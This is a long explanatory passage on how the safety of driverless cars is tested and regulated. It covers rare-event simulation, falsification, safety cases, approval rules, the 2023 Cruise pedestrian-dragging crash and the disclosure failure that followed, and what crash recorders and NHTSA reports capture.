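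An estimate that is correct on average can still be wrong in nearly every test. Suppose the car has a second flaw that makes it crash in one out of every 100,000 ordinary encounters, doubling its true crash rate. The altered simulator runs only about 1,000 ordinary encounters, so there is a 99% chance that the flaw never appears. The engineers then report half the true rate, with a misleadingly small margin of error. In the other 1% of cases, they see one such crash, which carries a weight of about 2 instead of 0.0002, and their estimate is about 50 times too high. These errors average out over many repetitions of the test, but a company normally runs it once.

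### From 20 times faster to 100,000

O'Kelly and colleagues were among the first to apply this to a complete driving system, including its cameras, which they treated as a black box. They simulated a car and five other vehicles on about 2 km of Interstate 80 in California. They trained neural networks to drive the other vehicles like the people in public video of the same road. Their program ran thousands of simulations, selected the most dangerous 1%, shifted the starting positions, speeds and driving styles of the other vehicles towards those cases, and repeated the process. By the end, the other vehicles tended to box the car in, and the ones behind it drove 20% faster.

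The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulation, which is a modest gain. For an event that happens about once in 100,000 runs, the typical error was still 45% after 100,000 accelerated runs, compared with 71% after the same number of ordinary runs. The dangerous events included near-collisions below a set time threshold as well as crashes, so fatal crashes would have been rarer still.

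The gain was modest partly because the weights become unstable when many things vary at once. The weight of a whole run is the product of the ratios for every decision by every vehicle. A driver who makes 10 decisions a second makes 600 in a minute. If the other drivers' behaviour is altered so slightly that the average squared ratio for one decision is 1.01, the average squared weight for a one-minute run is $1.01^{600}$, or about 390, with one such driver and $1.01^{6000}$, or nearly $10^{26}$, with 10. The number of runs needed grows roughly in line with that average, so a test that alters every decision by every driver would need far too many runs. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore allowed only small changes to the driving styles, which also limited the gain.

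*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) instead changes normal driving as little as possible. In its simulator, nearly all the vehicles drive normally nearly all the time, so nearly all the ratios are exactly 1. A formula estimates from moment to moment which nearby vehicle could cause a crash, and a neural network then sets the probability that this vehicle does something dangerous, such as cutting in. The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher reward. They penalised it for crashes with large weights, because these make the estimate unstable.

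The curse of rarity also made the network itself hard to train. Feng and colleagues showed this in a simpler task, in which a network had to learn to make surrounding traffic crash into the car. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed. Their "dense" version succeeded after deleting every moment without danger, which was 99.3% of the time steps, and joining up the rest. This is good evidence that Liu and Feng's argument matters in practice.

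The table gives the number of runs needed to estimate a crash rate to within 30%. The last two rows are for a real car on a test track. Its software received simulated traffic overlaid on the real road.

| Test by Feng and colleagues | Runs with ordinary traffic | Runs with altered traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
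| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

For the two-lane highway, the researchers checked the method against 234 million simulated runs with ordinary traffic. The car crashed about once in 310 runs with the altered traffic and once in 6.3 million with ordinary traffic, and after weighting the two results agreed. But the ordinary runs contained only about 37 crashes, so the check couldn't have caught an error much smaller than a sixth of the crash rate. No such check was possible on the tracks, since nobody can drive a real car through 25 million tests. The estimate there settled after 156 runs, but the engineers with the second flaw would have seen the same thing.

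### The latest results

The same research group, at the University of Michigan, has since extended the method to whole trips through a simulated town. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, on streets with roundabouts, traffic lights and an unprotected left turn. They estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. The test also revealed unexpected failures, including unnecessary stops at certain roundabouts, which Autoware's developers fixed after hearing about them.

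An earlier estimate from the group's simulator, in *TeraSim* (2025), was 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, or about 2,000 times the human rate. Part of the apparent improvement since then comes not from the software but from a change in the human rate used for comparison, which rose from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles. Using the older human rate, the newer result would be about 1,600 times the human rate.

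Autoware also crashes too often to be a hard test of the method. Because it crashes once every 330 miles, ordinary simulation needs only about 33,000 miles to estimate its crash rate with an error of 10%. A car at least as good as a human driver would be a harder test, but the companies that run such cars haven't made them available for a test like this. These crash rates are a poor guide to death rates as well. Human drivers have about 200 crashes for every death, and a car can easily have fewer crashes than they do but a larger share of fatal ones.

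*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes tests of a commercial self-driving truck system on a simulated highway. Another vehicle merged into the truck's lane while artificial noise distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Ordinary simulation found no failures, but two methods related to importance sampling did. The work aimed mainly to find and sort failures rather than to estimate how often the truck would have one.

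### Falsification

Much testing aims only to find failures. Falsification is a search, usually in simulation, for any situation in which the system violates its specification. It is appealing for black-box controllers because a single crash proves there is a flaw, and testers can cause one without knowing anything about the network's internals.

Most falsification methods give each simulated run a score for how close it came to failing, such as the smallest gap between the car and an obstacle. A program then searches for the scene with the lowest score. It might build a statistical model of how the score depends on the scene, or mutate and recombine the worst scenes so far. Every new scene normally needs a full simulation from the start. Many of these tools also rely on a tester being able to set the sensor readings directly, which works for a cruise control whose only input is the distance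 to the car in front, but not for a camera, whose images depend on where the car has driven.

*Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) therefore searches over scenes and lets the simulator work out the sensor readings, an approach called meta-planning. The search starts with a scene and the car's run through it, treated as a pair. Each step makes a small change to the scene, such as moving an obstacle, and updates the run to match, re-simulating only part of it to save computing time. The search looks for any pair in which the run violates the specification.

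Finding a crash thus becomes a route-finding problem, like planning a robot arm's path around a table, so researchers can use standard planning programs. One of them, the rapidly exploring random tree, picks a random target on the map, finds the nearest point it has already reached, takes a step from there towards the target, and repeats. The tree of tested scenes soon spreads into untested parts of the map. The method can use a score or expert knowledge if available, but it works without either. In experiments on a simulated car that steers around obstacles, it outperformed the alternatives that Elimelech and colleagues tested.

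One obstacle-avoiding car is a narrow basis for a general claim. *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (2024) also criticizes earlier tree searches, which built up a run by disturbing it step by step. It argues that many black-box simulators can't start in the middle of a run, and that many short simulations tend to reveal less than a few long ones. Meta-planning changes the scene instead, but it presumably still needs a simulator that can resume from a saved point, and a company's full driving simulator may not allow that.

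The larger weakness of falsification is that it doesn't estimate how likely a failure is. A search might return a scene that occurs every week or one that would occur once in a trillion miles, and the result doesn't show which. O'Kelly and colleagues prefer importance sampling because it also ranks failures by likelihood. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds that falsification usually covers only a small part of the space of failures. If a long search finds nothing, the car may be safe, or the search may not have covered the scenes where it fails.

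A search with full control of the traffic can also always cause a crash, because other drivers can hit any car, however well it drives. The tester therefore has to rule out crashes that no driver could have avoided. In a separate test of 14 driving skills, Liu and colleagues calculated how hard the car would have to brake in each case and dropped the cases that required harder braking than human drivers manage. Autoware passed six of the 14. It had a collision in 26 of the 33 cases in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk.

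A failure like that needs no further statistics, but a pass is harder to interpret. In Part I of the same study (2026), Liu and colleagues calculate how confident a tester can be after a series of passes. They assume that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. That assumption is reasonable for brakes and tyres, but a neural network can respond very differently to two scenes that look alike to a person.

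### Where do the odds come from?

Importance sampling can estimate the probability of a crash, but only if the odds it starts from are correct. In the invented example, the engineers assumed that one encounter in 10,000 is a sharp cut-in. If the real figure is one in 2,500, the true crash rate is four times their estimate, and running more simulations would not reveal the error.

They could check this particular figure by recording about a million encounters on real roads. But the sampling-error formula applies to other drivers' behaviour as well as to crashes. If a dangerous manoeuvre happens once in 10 million miles, measuring its frequency to within 10% takes a billion miles of recordings, so building the simulator requires the real-world miles it was supposed to save.

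Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoid this difficulty because they study AI agents rather than traffic. They use importance sampling to estimate how often the agents do very unlikely things, in over 300 cases with probabilities as low as one in a billion. All the randomness comes from the agent's own choices, and the model assigns those a known probability. *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026) proves that its estimates are accurate even when a great many things vary at once, but the proof is for quantities that follow a bell curve. Both papers suggest that these methods can handle extremely rare events when the underlying probabilities are known, but nobody has specified those probabilities for human drivers.

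The Michigan researchers have become more careful about this. In 2023, Feng and colleagues argued that their simulated traffic could represent a car's safety in the real world because it came entirely from real driving data. Liu and colleagues now accept in Part I that such data contain too few dangerous events to get the crash rate right, so they add human error by hand. At each moment, a simulated driver has a small chance of failing to notice one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The researchers then repeatedly adjust the frequencies of different errors until the mix of crash types matches the statistics.

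The simulated human drivers have 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in the Michigan records. Much of this agreement is built in, because the researchers tuned the drivers' errors to crash statistics. Different mixtures of errors could also produce the same totals. For example, drivers who never see the other car might cause as many crashes among humans as drivers who see it but misjudge the gap, yet a driverless car might avoid the first kind every time and be hit by the second. Liu and colleagues had no real-world data to compare with the simulation's traffic density, speeds and waiting times at lights.

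Crash statistics also describe people driving among other people. O'Kelly and colleagues pointed out that highway recordings don't show how drivers behave around a driverless car, and drivers who expect it to give way may well cut in more often. According to *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), existing simulations of dangerous situations often leave out the other driver's emergency response, so their collisions are too aggressive. A real driver who has cut in too closely usually notices and swerves back. Leaving that out makes a driverless car look less safe than it is, and there is no reason to expect this to cancel the opposite bias that comes from leaving out a kind of human error.

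A simulator can't reveal failures it has no way to generate. Their probability in the simulation is zero, and reweighting can't change that. Feng and colleagues' simulator varies the vehicles and the shape of the road, but they list weather, roadworks and other conditions as things still to add. In the TeraSim test, Autoware's planning software received the exact position of every object around it, so it could never mistake one thing for another, and the test could not have reproduced the danger to the man with the carpet.

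More detailed simulators can shrink this gap, and falsification can search whatever they contain. But strange scenes may not be the main problem. In research cited in Part I, over 90% of driverless-car crashes happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. The Michigan method adds danger at moments when a typical human driver would be likely to crash, so a short test will probably miss the second flaw from the invented example, where a car fails in situations any person could handle.

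Simulation is more reliable when it compares two releases of the same software. If the new one crashes three times as often as the old one in the same simulated traffic, the company has good reason to hold it back, even if both rates are wrong. A lower crash rate is weaker evidence that the new release is safer, because it may mishandle something the simulator leaves out.

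## How are vehicles allowed on the road without proof, and why can one crash stop them?

Neither road miles nor simulation can yet show that a driverless car rarely kills, but thousands of them already carry passengers. Companies and regulators have made this possible by limiting where the cars drive, withdrawing human supervisors in stages, and weighing many pieces of partial evidence. Some rare failures therefore appear only once the cars are in service, and a single one can stop a whole fleet.

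### What stands in for proof

The simplest substitute for proof is to restrict where the vehicles operate. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Deployment*, Shetty, Tavafoghi and colleagues estimated the crash risk for human drivers on 12 miles of the Pacific Coast Highway in California. About eight left turns in 10 million ended in a crash, 26 times the rate for lane changes. Left turns at the worst intersection were about 100 times as dangerous as those at the safest. A company can avoid much of the risk by avoiding a few bad intersections, provided that the places that are hard for people are also the hard ones for its software. However, a good record inside the restricted area is weak evidence of safety anywhere else.

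Companies also start with a trained safety driver at the wheel and remove the driver once interventions become rare enough. There is no agreed figure for "rare enough", and safety drivers do not reliably prevent crashes. One was on board when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. More recently, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, Uber's robotaxi partner in Texas, over 16 crashes that happened under human supervision. Jones reports in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* that records show the safety monitor trying to intervene in only one of them.

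The most ambitious substitute for proof is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides one broad claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test. For the man crouching over the carpet, a narrow claim might be that the car never drives over an object that could be a person. The argument could be that the software brakes for anything above a certain height, and the evidence could come from track tests with crouching dummies. A reviewer would then look for gaps, such as missing evidence that the sensors measure height correctly at dusk.

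The best-known standard for such arguments is UL 4600, which the American standards body Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. Koopman, the engineer who wants to count every crash regardless of fault, led the drafting. UL 4600 lists hazards and topics that a company must either address or justify leaving out, and it calls for independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark or required mileage. The company must also monitor its assumptions after launch and revise the argument when one turns out to be false. The standard is voluntary in the United States, and developers such as Waymo and Aurora, a driverless-truck company, have published their own safety-case frameworks.

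A safety case makes good use of evidence that would prove little by itself, and it requires a company to write down its assumptions. But the company usually writes the argument about its own product, and it can't supply evidence about a hazard nobody has thought of. Rare combinations of familiar things are the hazards most likely to be missing from the safety case.

### The rules in America, Britain and the European Union

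American manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA doesn't approve a car before it goes on sale, though it can investigate defects afterwards and force a recall. The standards mostly cover equipment, and none of them tests how well software drives.

A car without a steering wheel or pedals can break these rules even if it drives well, so its maker may need an exemption. Federal law has long limited such exemptions to 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer. Amazon's Zoox received the first commercial one for a driverless car in July 2026, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). The government has also proposed changing the standards themselves. It would drop the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In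 Autonomous Vehicles*, and the manual turn-signal requirement for cars that only software can drive. The turn-signal proposal would change only one standard and would not authorise any vehicle, according to Tesla Mag's *Robotaxis sans volant* (2026). These changes make driverless cars easier to build but don't address whether a car could mistake a person for an object.

Driverless trucks met a similar obstacle because a truck driver who stops on a motorway shoulder must set out warning triangles, which a truck with nobody aboard can't do. The federal trucking regulator refused Aurora's request to use flashing beacons on the cab in 2024, then granted a five-year exemption starting October 7, 2026. A drivers' association had asked how the beacons would work on a truck lying on its side. The agency replied that triangles can fall over too, and that it had no data suggesting beacons fail more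 often, as Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* reported. When a failure is so rare that nobody has data on it, a lot depends on which side has to supply the data, and in this case it was the objectors.

States decide whether a driverless vehicle may use their roads, and their rules differ widely. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and deployment, and the Public Utilities Commission authorizes companies to charge fares. Uber chose Arizona for its tests partly because the state regulated so little, according to *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022).

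In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to authorise a vehicle before it can legally drive itself, and a named company to take responsibility for how it drives. The Act's safety principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes drunk drivers, but it is harder to measure, since accident statistics don't count careful drivers separately. The government planned to offer permits for pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

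The European Union also requires approval before sale. Under its 2022 regulation for fully automated vehicles, a national authority audits the manufacturer's safety management and tests the vehicle. Each country still decides where such vehicles may operate. The regulation limited approvals to small series, which for passenger cars means at most 1,500 of each type per year.

It also includes an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is one death per 300 million miles, or about 0.33 per 100 million, which is less than a third of the American rate. By the $3/n$ rule, a fleet would need to drive 900 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it met the target. The 1,500 cars in a year's quota, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take 12 years to drive that far. European authorities therefore have to rely on argument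 about as much as American ones do. The main difference is that in Europe someone outside the company examines the argument before launch.

### Is it better to deploy early?

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report, that waiting for proof could itself lead to deaths. They used a model to compare allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, the 10% policy saved more lives under every set of conditions they tried for how fast the cars spread and improved, in some cases more than half a million.

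Even a small improvement saves many people when it applies to a large share of driving, and cars already on the road can improve faster, but both claims need testing.

Nobody could apply the 10% threshold in practice. By RAND's formula, a fleet would need to drive about 50 billion miles to show that a car 10% safer than human drivers was safer at all. The hypothetical fleet of 660,000 cars that does 1% of American driving would take 18 months to drive that far. A regulator who adopted the policy would in effect be approving cars that their makers believed were slightly safer.

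Advocates have also overestimated the eventual benefit. Companies used to cite an NHTSA finding that attributed 94% of crashes to drivers, as though software would prevent them all. Shetty and colleagues explain that NHTSA had warned against reading the figure as a measure of fault, and that several studies put the likely reduction closer to 50%. Impaired driving is involved in 28% of fatal crashes, distraction in 9% and traffic violations in 15%. These add up to 52%, or less if some crashes involve more than one of them. Waymo's claim of 82% fewer injury crashes suggests that 50% may be too pessimistic for a good system, though its record is still too short to judge the effect on deaths.

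Another objection is that the risk falls on people who never agreed to it. Macrae describes self-driving cars learning by trial and error on public streets as an experiment that puts citizens at direct risk. Pedestrians never agreed to share the road with drunk drivers either, which is a good reply if the cars make pedestrians safer. But fewer road deaths overall wouldn't guarantee that. Pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users make up about 20% of American road deaths. If driverless cars cut the other deaths by 30% but raised these by 50%, the total would fall by 14%, enough to pass RAND's threshold.

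The objection about setbacks is the most serious, because the direct benefit of starting early is small. If driverless cars did 1% of American driving and were 10% safer than human drivers, they would save about 37 lives a year. If they later did 10% of the driving at half the human death rate, they would save about 1,800 lives a year. A bad crash that delayed this later stage by one year would cancel about 50 years of the early benefit. Likewise, an early start that brought the later stage forward by a year would save far more lives than the early cars save directly. So the case for deploying early depends mainly on whether it speeds up mass deployment or provokes a backlash.

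### The Cruise crash

The best evidence on backlash comes from Cruise, a San Francisco robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) bought in 2016. By the autumn of 2023, it had permission to carry paying passengers without a safety driver and was planning to expand, although the DMV had asked it to scale back in August after one of its cars collided with a fire truck.

On the evening of October 2, an empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the intersection, against the pedestrian signal. This timeline comes from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which draws on two investigations that Cruise (2024) commissioned and released. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the crash.

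| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened | Speed of the Cruise car (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk and starts across the Cruise car's lane | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves that lane and soon stops in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocks her way | 13.5 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She falls into the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it | 18.4 |
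| −0.25 | The software sends commands to brake and steer | 19.1 |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her, and its front wheel then runs over her | 18.6 |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again with her underneath | up to 7.7 |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet | 0 |

The car accelerated the whole time she was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. Nearly five seconds before the impact, the paths the software predicted for the woman and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision, but the software didn't check whether two other road users might hit each other.

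Exponent doubted that the car could have avoided hitting her even if it had reacted to the first collision. Koopman points to a calculation in Exponent's own analysis, according to which the car would have avoided contact if it had braked as soon as she entered the lane. A car braking at 0.8 g from 18.4 mph needs about 14 feet to stop, which leaves the software roughly a quarter of a second to react, less time than any human driver needs.

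The dragging, however, began with the software misclassifying the collision. After an impact, Cruise's software either kept the car stopped or made it pull over, depending on where the car had been hit. The woman was so close that the car's laser scanners detected only her raised leg, off to one side, so the software recorded a side impact and ordered the car to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but it drove on because an error in its map mislabelled the lane's edge. It stopped after 20 feet only because her body made a wheel slip, which triggered a separate safeguard. Otherwise it might have gone up to 100 feet. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

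This was a rare combination of familiar events. Pulling over after a minor bump is sensible, and cities had complained about stranded robotaxis blocking traffic. Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault in the narrow sense, since the rule worked as designed in a situation its designers hadn't prepared for. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for a human to take a look. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already dragging the woman, so a pause of a few seconds might have been enough. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

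### What Cruise told the regulators

Early press reports blamed Cruise's car and left out the Nissan. Cruise's executives spent the night trying to correct this, and showed journalists a video that did not show the car dragging the woman. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer wrote to colleagues that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. More than 100 employees knew this by the time Cruise met its regulators later that day.

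In those meetings, Cruise planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". Quinn Emanuel concluded that a poor internet connection had probably prevented NHTSA and the DMV from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging. City officials saw a clear copy that afternoon, noticed the second movement and asked about it. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA after one day and 10 days both left out the dragging.

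The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. It said the car's behaviour raised doubts about how the rest of the fleet would respond around pedestrians, and that the omission had hindered its oversight. The order applied only in California, but within days Cruise paused driverless operations everywhere. In November it recalled all 950 of its automated driving systems. Eleven employees involved in the briefings left, the chief executive resigned, and in December Cruise cut 24% of its staff.

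Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It also mentioned some evidence that two senior employees were relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. The firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, noted that the firm's account contained nothing about GM's internal discussions. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise paid a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, so no court ruled on intent. The press reported that Cruise settled with the injured woman for $8 million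 or more.

These sums were tiny compared with Cruise's other costs. It had lost over $10 billion since 2016 on revenue of less than $500 million, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand it (Mathews, 2024, *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*).

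GM didn't mention the crash, and Cruise was already resuming operations, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. But ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous vehicle* recounts that GM had cut its spending after the crash, and Cruise had spent most of a year off the road while its main competitor kept growing. The crash and Cruise's handling of it most likely turned an expensive but promising project into one that GM no longer wanted to pay for. Koopman thinks the failure to disclose did more damage than the crash itself. The DMV's first reason for the suspension would still have applied if Cruise had been candid, though the suspension might have been shorter.

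### One fault in every car

When a human driver causes a terrible crash, a court can take away that driver's licence. The crash reveals little about other drivers, who have different habits and weaknesses. Cars that run the same software are in effect the same driver, so a crash by one can reveal a weakness in all of them.

This matters even when the average death rate is the same. Suppose that one software release in 100 has a flaw that kills once per million miles, and the other 99 never kill anyone. Averaged over all releases, that is one death per 100 million miles, about the human rate. But a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would kill about four people in its first week with the bad release. A fleet that did 1% of American driving would kill about 640 that week, nearly as many as now die on all American roads in a week. Human error doesn't come in bursts like this, because millions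 of drivers don't all acquire the same new fault overnight.

Cruise's chief executive called the October crash an "extremely rare event" and kept the fleet running. He may have been right, but he had no way of knowing. It was the first pedestrian injury in about 5 million miles of Cruise's driving, and one event over that distance gives a 95% Poisson interval of 0.9 million to about 200 million miles for the average gap between such injuries. But the crash revealed a failure mechanism that every Cruise car shared, so it was reasonable to stop them all until engineers understood it, even though the injury rate was still very uncertain.

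Shared software also has a great advantage because one repair can reach every car, whereas human drivers learn very little from one another's crashes. Cruise wrote an update that it said would have kept the car stationary on October 2.

A regulator doesn't always need to stop a whole service. California's ban on Waymo in November 2026 covered only freeways, and the rest of the service kept running. A partial ban works when a fault is limited to one part of the operating area, but it wouldn't address a car moving off with a person underneath, because that could happen on any street.

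### How many deaths will people accept?

Public attitudes affect how regulators and investors react, and surveys suggest that people want driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu, 2019) surveyed 499 people in China about whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some answered about self-driving cars and others about human-driven ones, so no respondent compared the two directly. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be equally accepted. By a stricter criterion, half of the respondents wanted a risk about 100 times lower than the existing traffic risk.

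The wide gap between these two answers suggests that people don't have a precise number in mind, and few could have had any experience of a driverless taxi. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan looked at the reasons in three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants, published in 2021. Part of the explanation was distrust of algorithms. Another part was that most people consider themselves better than the average driver, so a car slightly safer than average seems to them less safe than driving themselves.

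People's behavior is more encouraging for the industry than their answers to researchers. Waymo's paid rides rose tenfold in about two years, during which its cars were involved in widely reported fatal crashes. But ridership reflects only the choices of passengers, and pedestrians can't choose whether to be exposed to the cars. None of those deaths seems to have been the software's fault, either, so no one yet knows how the public would react to a death that Waymo's software plainly caused.

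The public's safety standard is hard for engineers to meet, but showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes far fewer miles if the car meets that standard than if it is only slightly safer.

### Do rare failures explain the slow progress?

Regulation explains only part of the delay, at least in America. Arizona has had permissive rules for years, but Waymo's fleet in Phoenix is still only about 500 cars. In Britain and the European Union, however, companies have had to wait for the law.

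Cost is a more serious rival explanation. GM expected to save over $1 billion a year by leaving the robotaxi business, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development*. But cost and rare failures are hard to separate, because companies pay for detailed maps, remote staff and extra sensors, and expand slowly from city to city, largely to guard against unusual events. Caution also makes a taxi slower. In a model by Shetty and colleagues, a driverless car turning left while parked or queuing vehicles block its view would have to wait more than three minutes to match the crash risk of human drivers. A company can route its cars around such turns, but this makes trips longer.

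Any private Tesla owner can buy the company's supervised driving software, but fewer than 2,000 of its unsupervised taxis were on the Texas register in late November 2026. The price of the car can't explain the difference, because the taxis include ordinary Model Ys. Unlike the supervised cars, the taxis have nobody there to catch the software's mistakes. Some of those mistakes may still be fairly common, in which case the rarest failures are not yet Tesla's problem.

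Waymo has grown from a small service to more than 4,000 cars without settling the question of deaths, so rare failures don't prevent a company from reaching that size. At present, money and the supply of cars may well limit Waymo more. Rare failures become a bigger constraint as a fleet grows, because a flaw that would have taken a small fleet decades to encounter will turn up within months in a large one. The regulator may then have to take hundreds of thousands of cars off the road instead of 950.

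## What is recorded in a crash, and how is it reconstructed?

After a driverless car hits someone, its operator has to find out whether the rest of the fleet might do the same. There is no driver to interview, and the person it hit may be dead, so most of the evidence is data the car stored. How much it stored depends on which recorders it had and what they were designed to save.

### What an ordinary car records

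Nearly all new American cars contain an event data recorder, a small memory that keeps data from the last few seconds before a crash. Carmakers don't have to install one, but NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) lists what it must store if they do.

At present the recorder must keep the car's speed, how far the driver pressed the accelerator, and whether the brake was on, sampled twice a second for the five seconds before the crash. During the crash, it stores the change in speed 100 times a second for up to a quarter of a second, which shows how violent the impact was. It also stores whether the driver wore a seat belt and when the airbags fired. The rule covers steering and anti-lock braking only if the carmaker chooses to record them.

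A car travelling at 44 mph covers 32 feet in the half second between samples, and the recorder could miss a driver briefly touching the brake in that time. NHTSA's research also found that five seconds of data is often too little to capture the important manoeuvres in crashes at intersections or crashes where a car leaves the road. From September 2028, carmakers must therefore start fitting recorders that keep 20 seconds of data at 10 samples a second, and large manufacturers have until September 2031 to do so in every car that has a recorder. Manufacturers had asked for more time partly because the recorder needs enough reserve power to save the extra data if the crash cuts off the car's electricity.

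Even the new recorders will record nothing about the car's surroundings. They can show that a car braked hard, but not whether it braked for a child or a plastic bag. They also save data only if the impact exceeds a threshold or sets off a device such as an airbag, and hitting a pedestrian may do neither.

When a car can drive itself some of the time, investigators also need to know whether the person or the automation was driving. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that can keep themselves in lane on motorways, requires a separate data storage system for automated driving. The system makes a time-stamped entry whenever the automation switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or is overridden by the driver. These entries can show who had control, but very little about why the car did what it did. The United States doesn't apply UN vehicle rules.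 A group at the engineering institute IEEE asked NHTSA to adopt a standard for such recorders, but the agency's final rule doesn't include it.

### The developer's log and other people's video

The developer's log is by far the most detailed record. It can contain the raw output of the cameras, radar and lidar (laser scanners), the objects the software detected, the label it gave each one, the paths it predicted for them, and the route it planned in response. If an event data recorder shows that a car never braked for a pedestrian, the log can show whether the software failed to detect her, mistook her for something else, or detected her correctly but expected her to stop.

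But the company designs the log, stores it and owns the tools for reading it. Even outsiders with the legal power to obtain the log usually need the company's help to interpret it.

Video from security cameras, phones and other cars is valuable because the company doesn't control it and because it can show things outside the car's view. But a cheap camera can make a well-lit street look black, and a wide-angle lens makes distances hard to judge.

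### What companies have to report

The public learns about most driverless crashes from the reports that companies file under NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in 2021 and amended in 2025. The order applies if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. A company must report a serious crash within five days of learning of it, such as when somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist. Less serious driverless crashes go into a monthly report.

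Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold from the public the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. Tesla withheld the written accounts of its robotaxi crashes in 2025. Without those fields, a reader can learn that a car hit a cyclist at 12 mph, but not how it happened or whether a car running the same software had hit a cyclist before.

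Even complete reports are easy to miscount. Jang reduced 3,773 filings up to August 2026 to 2,668 separate crashes by removing superseded versions, duplicates from different companies, crashes in car parks and cases where the automation wasn't confirmed to be on. Companies also fill in the form differently. When no human is on board, Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A search of the 2021–2024 crashes for "None" returns 455 involving Waymo and one involving any other company.

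The written accounts leave out important facts too. Of the 112 crashes in which the form recorded an airbag deployment, at least 20 had accounts that didn't mention it. At least 237 of the 512 accounts of crashes with a named police agency didn't mention the police. A field can also mean something different for a robotaxi than for an ordinary car. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. According to Jang, this is because operators collect any car that can't resume driving itself, even if it is barely damaged.

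These reports are useful for counting crashes and spotting patterns. Working out how a particular crash happened takes the underlying records.

### Putting the records together

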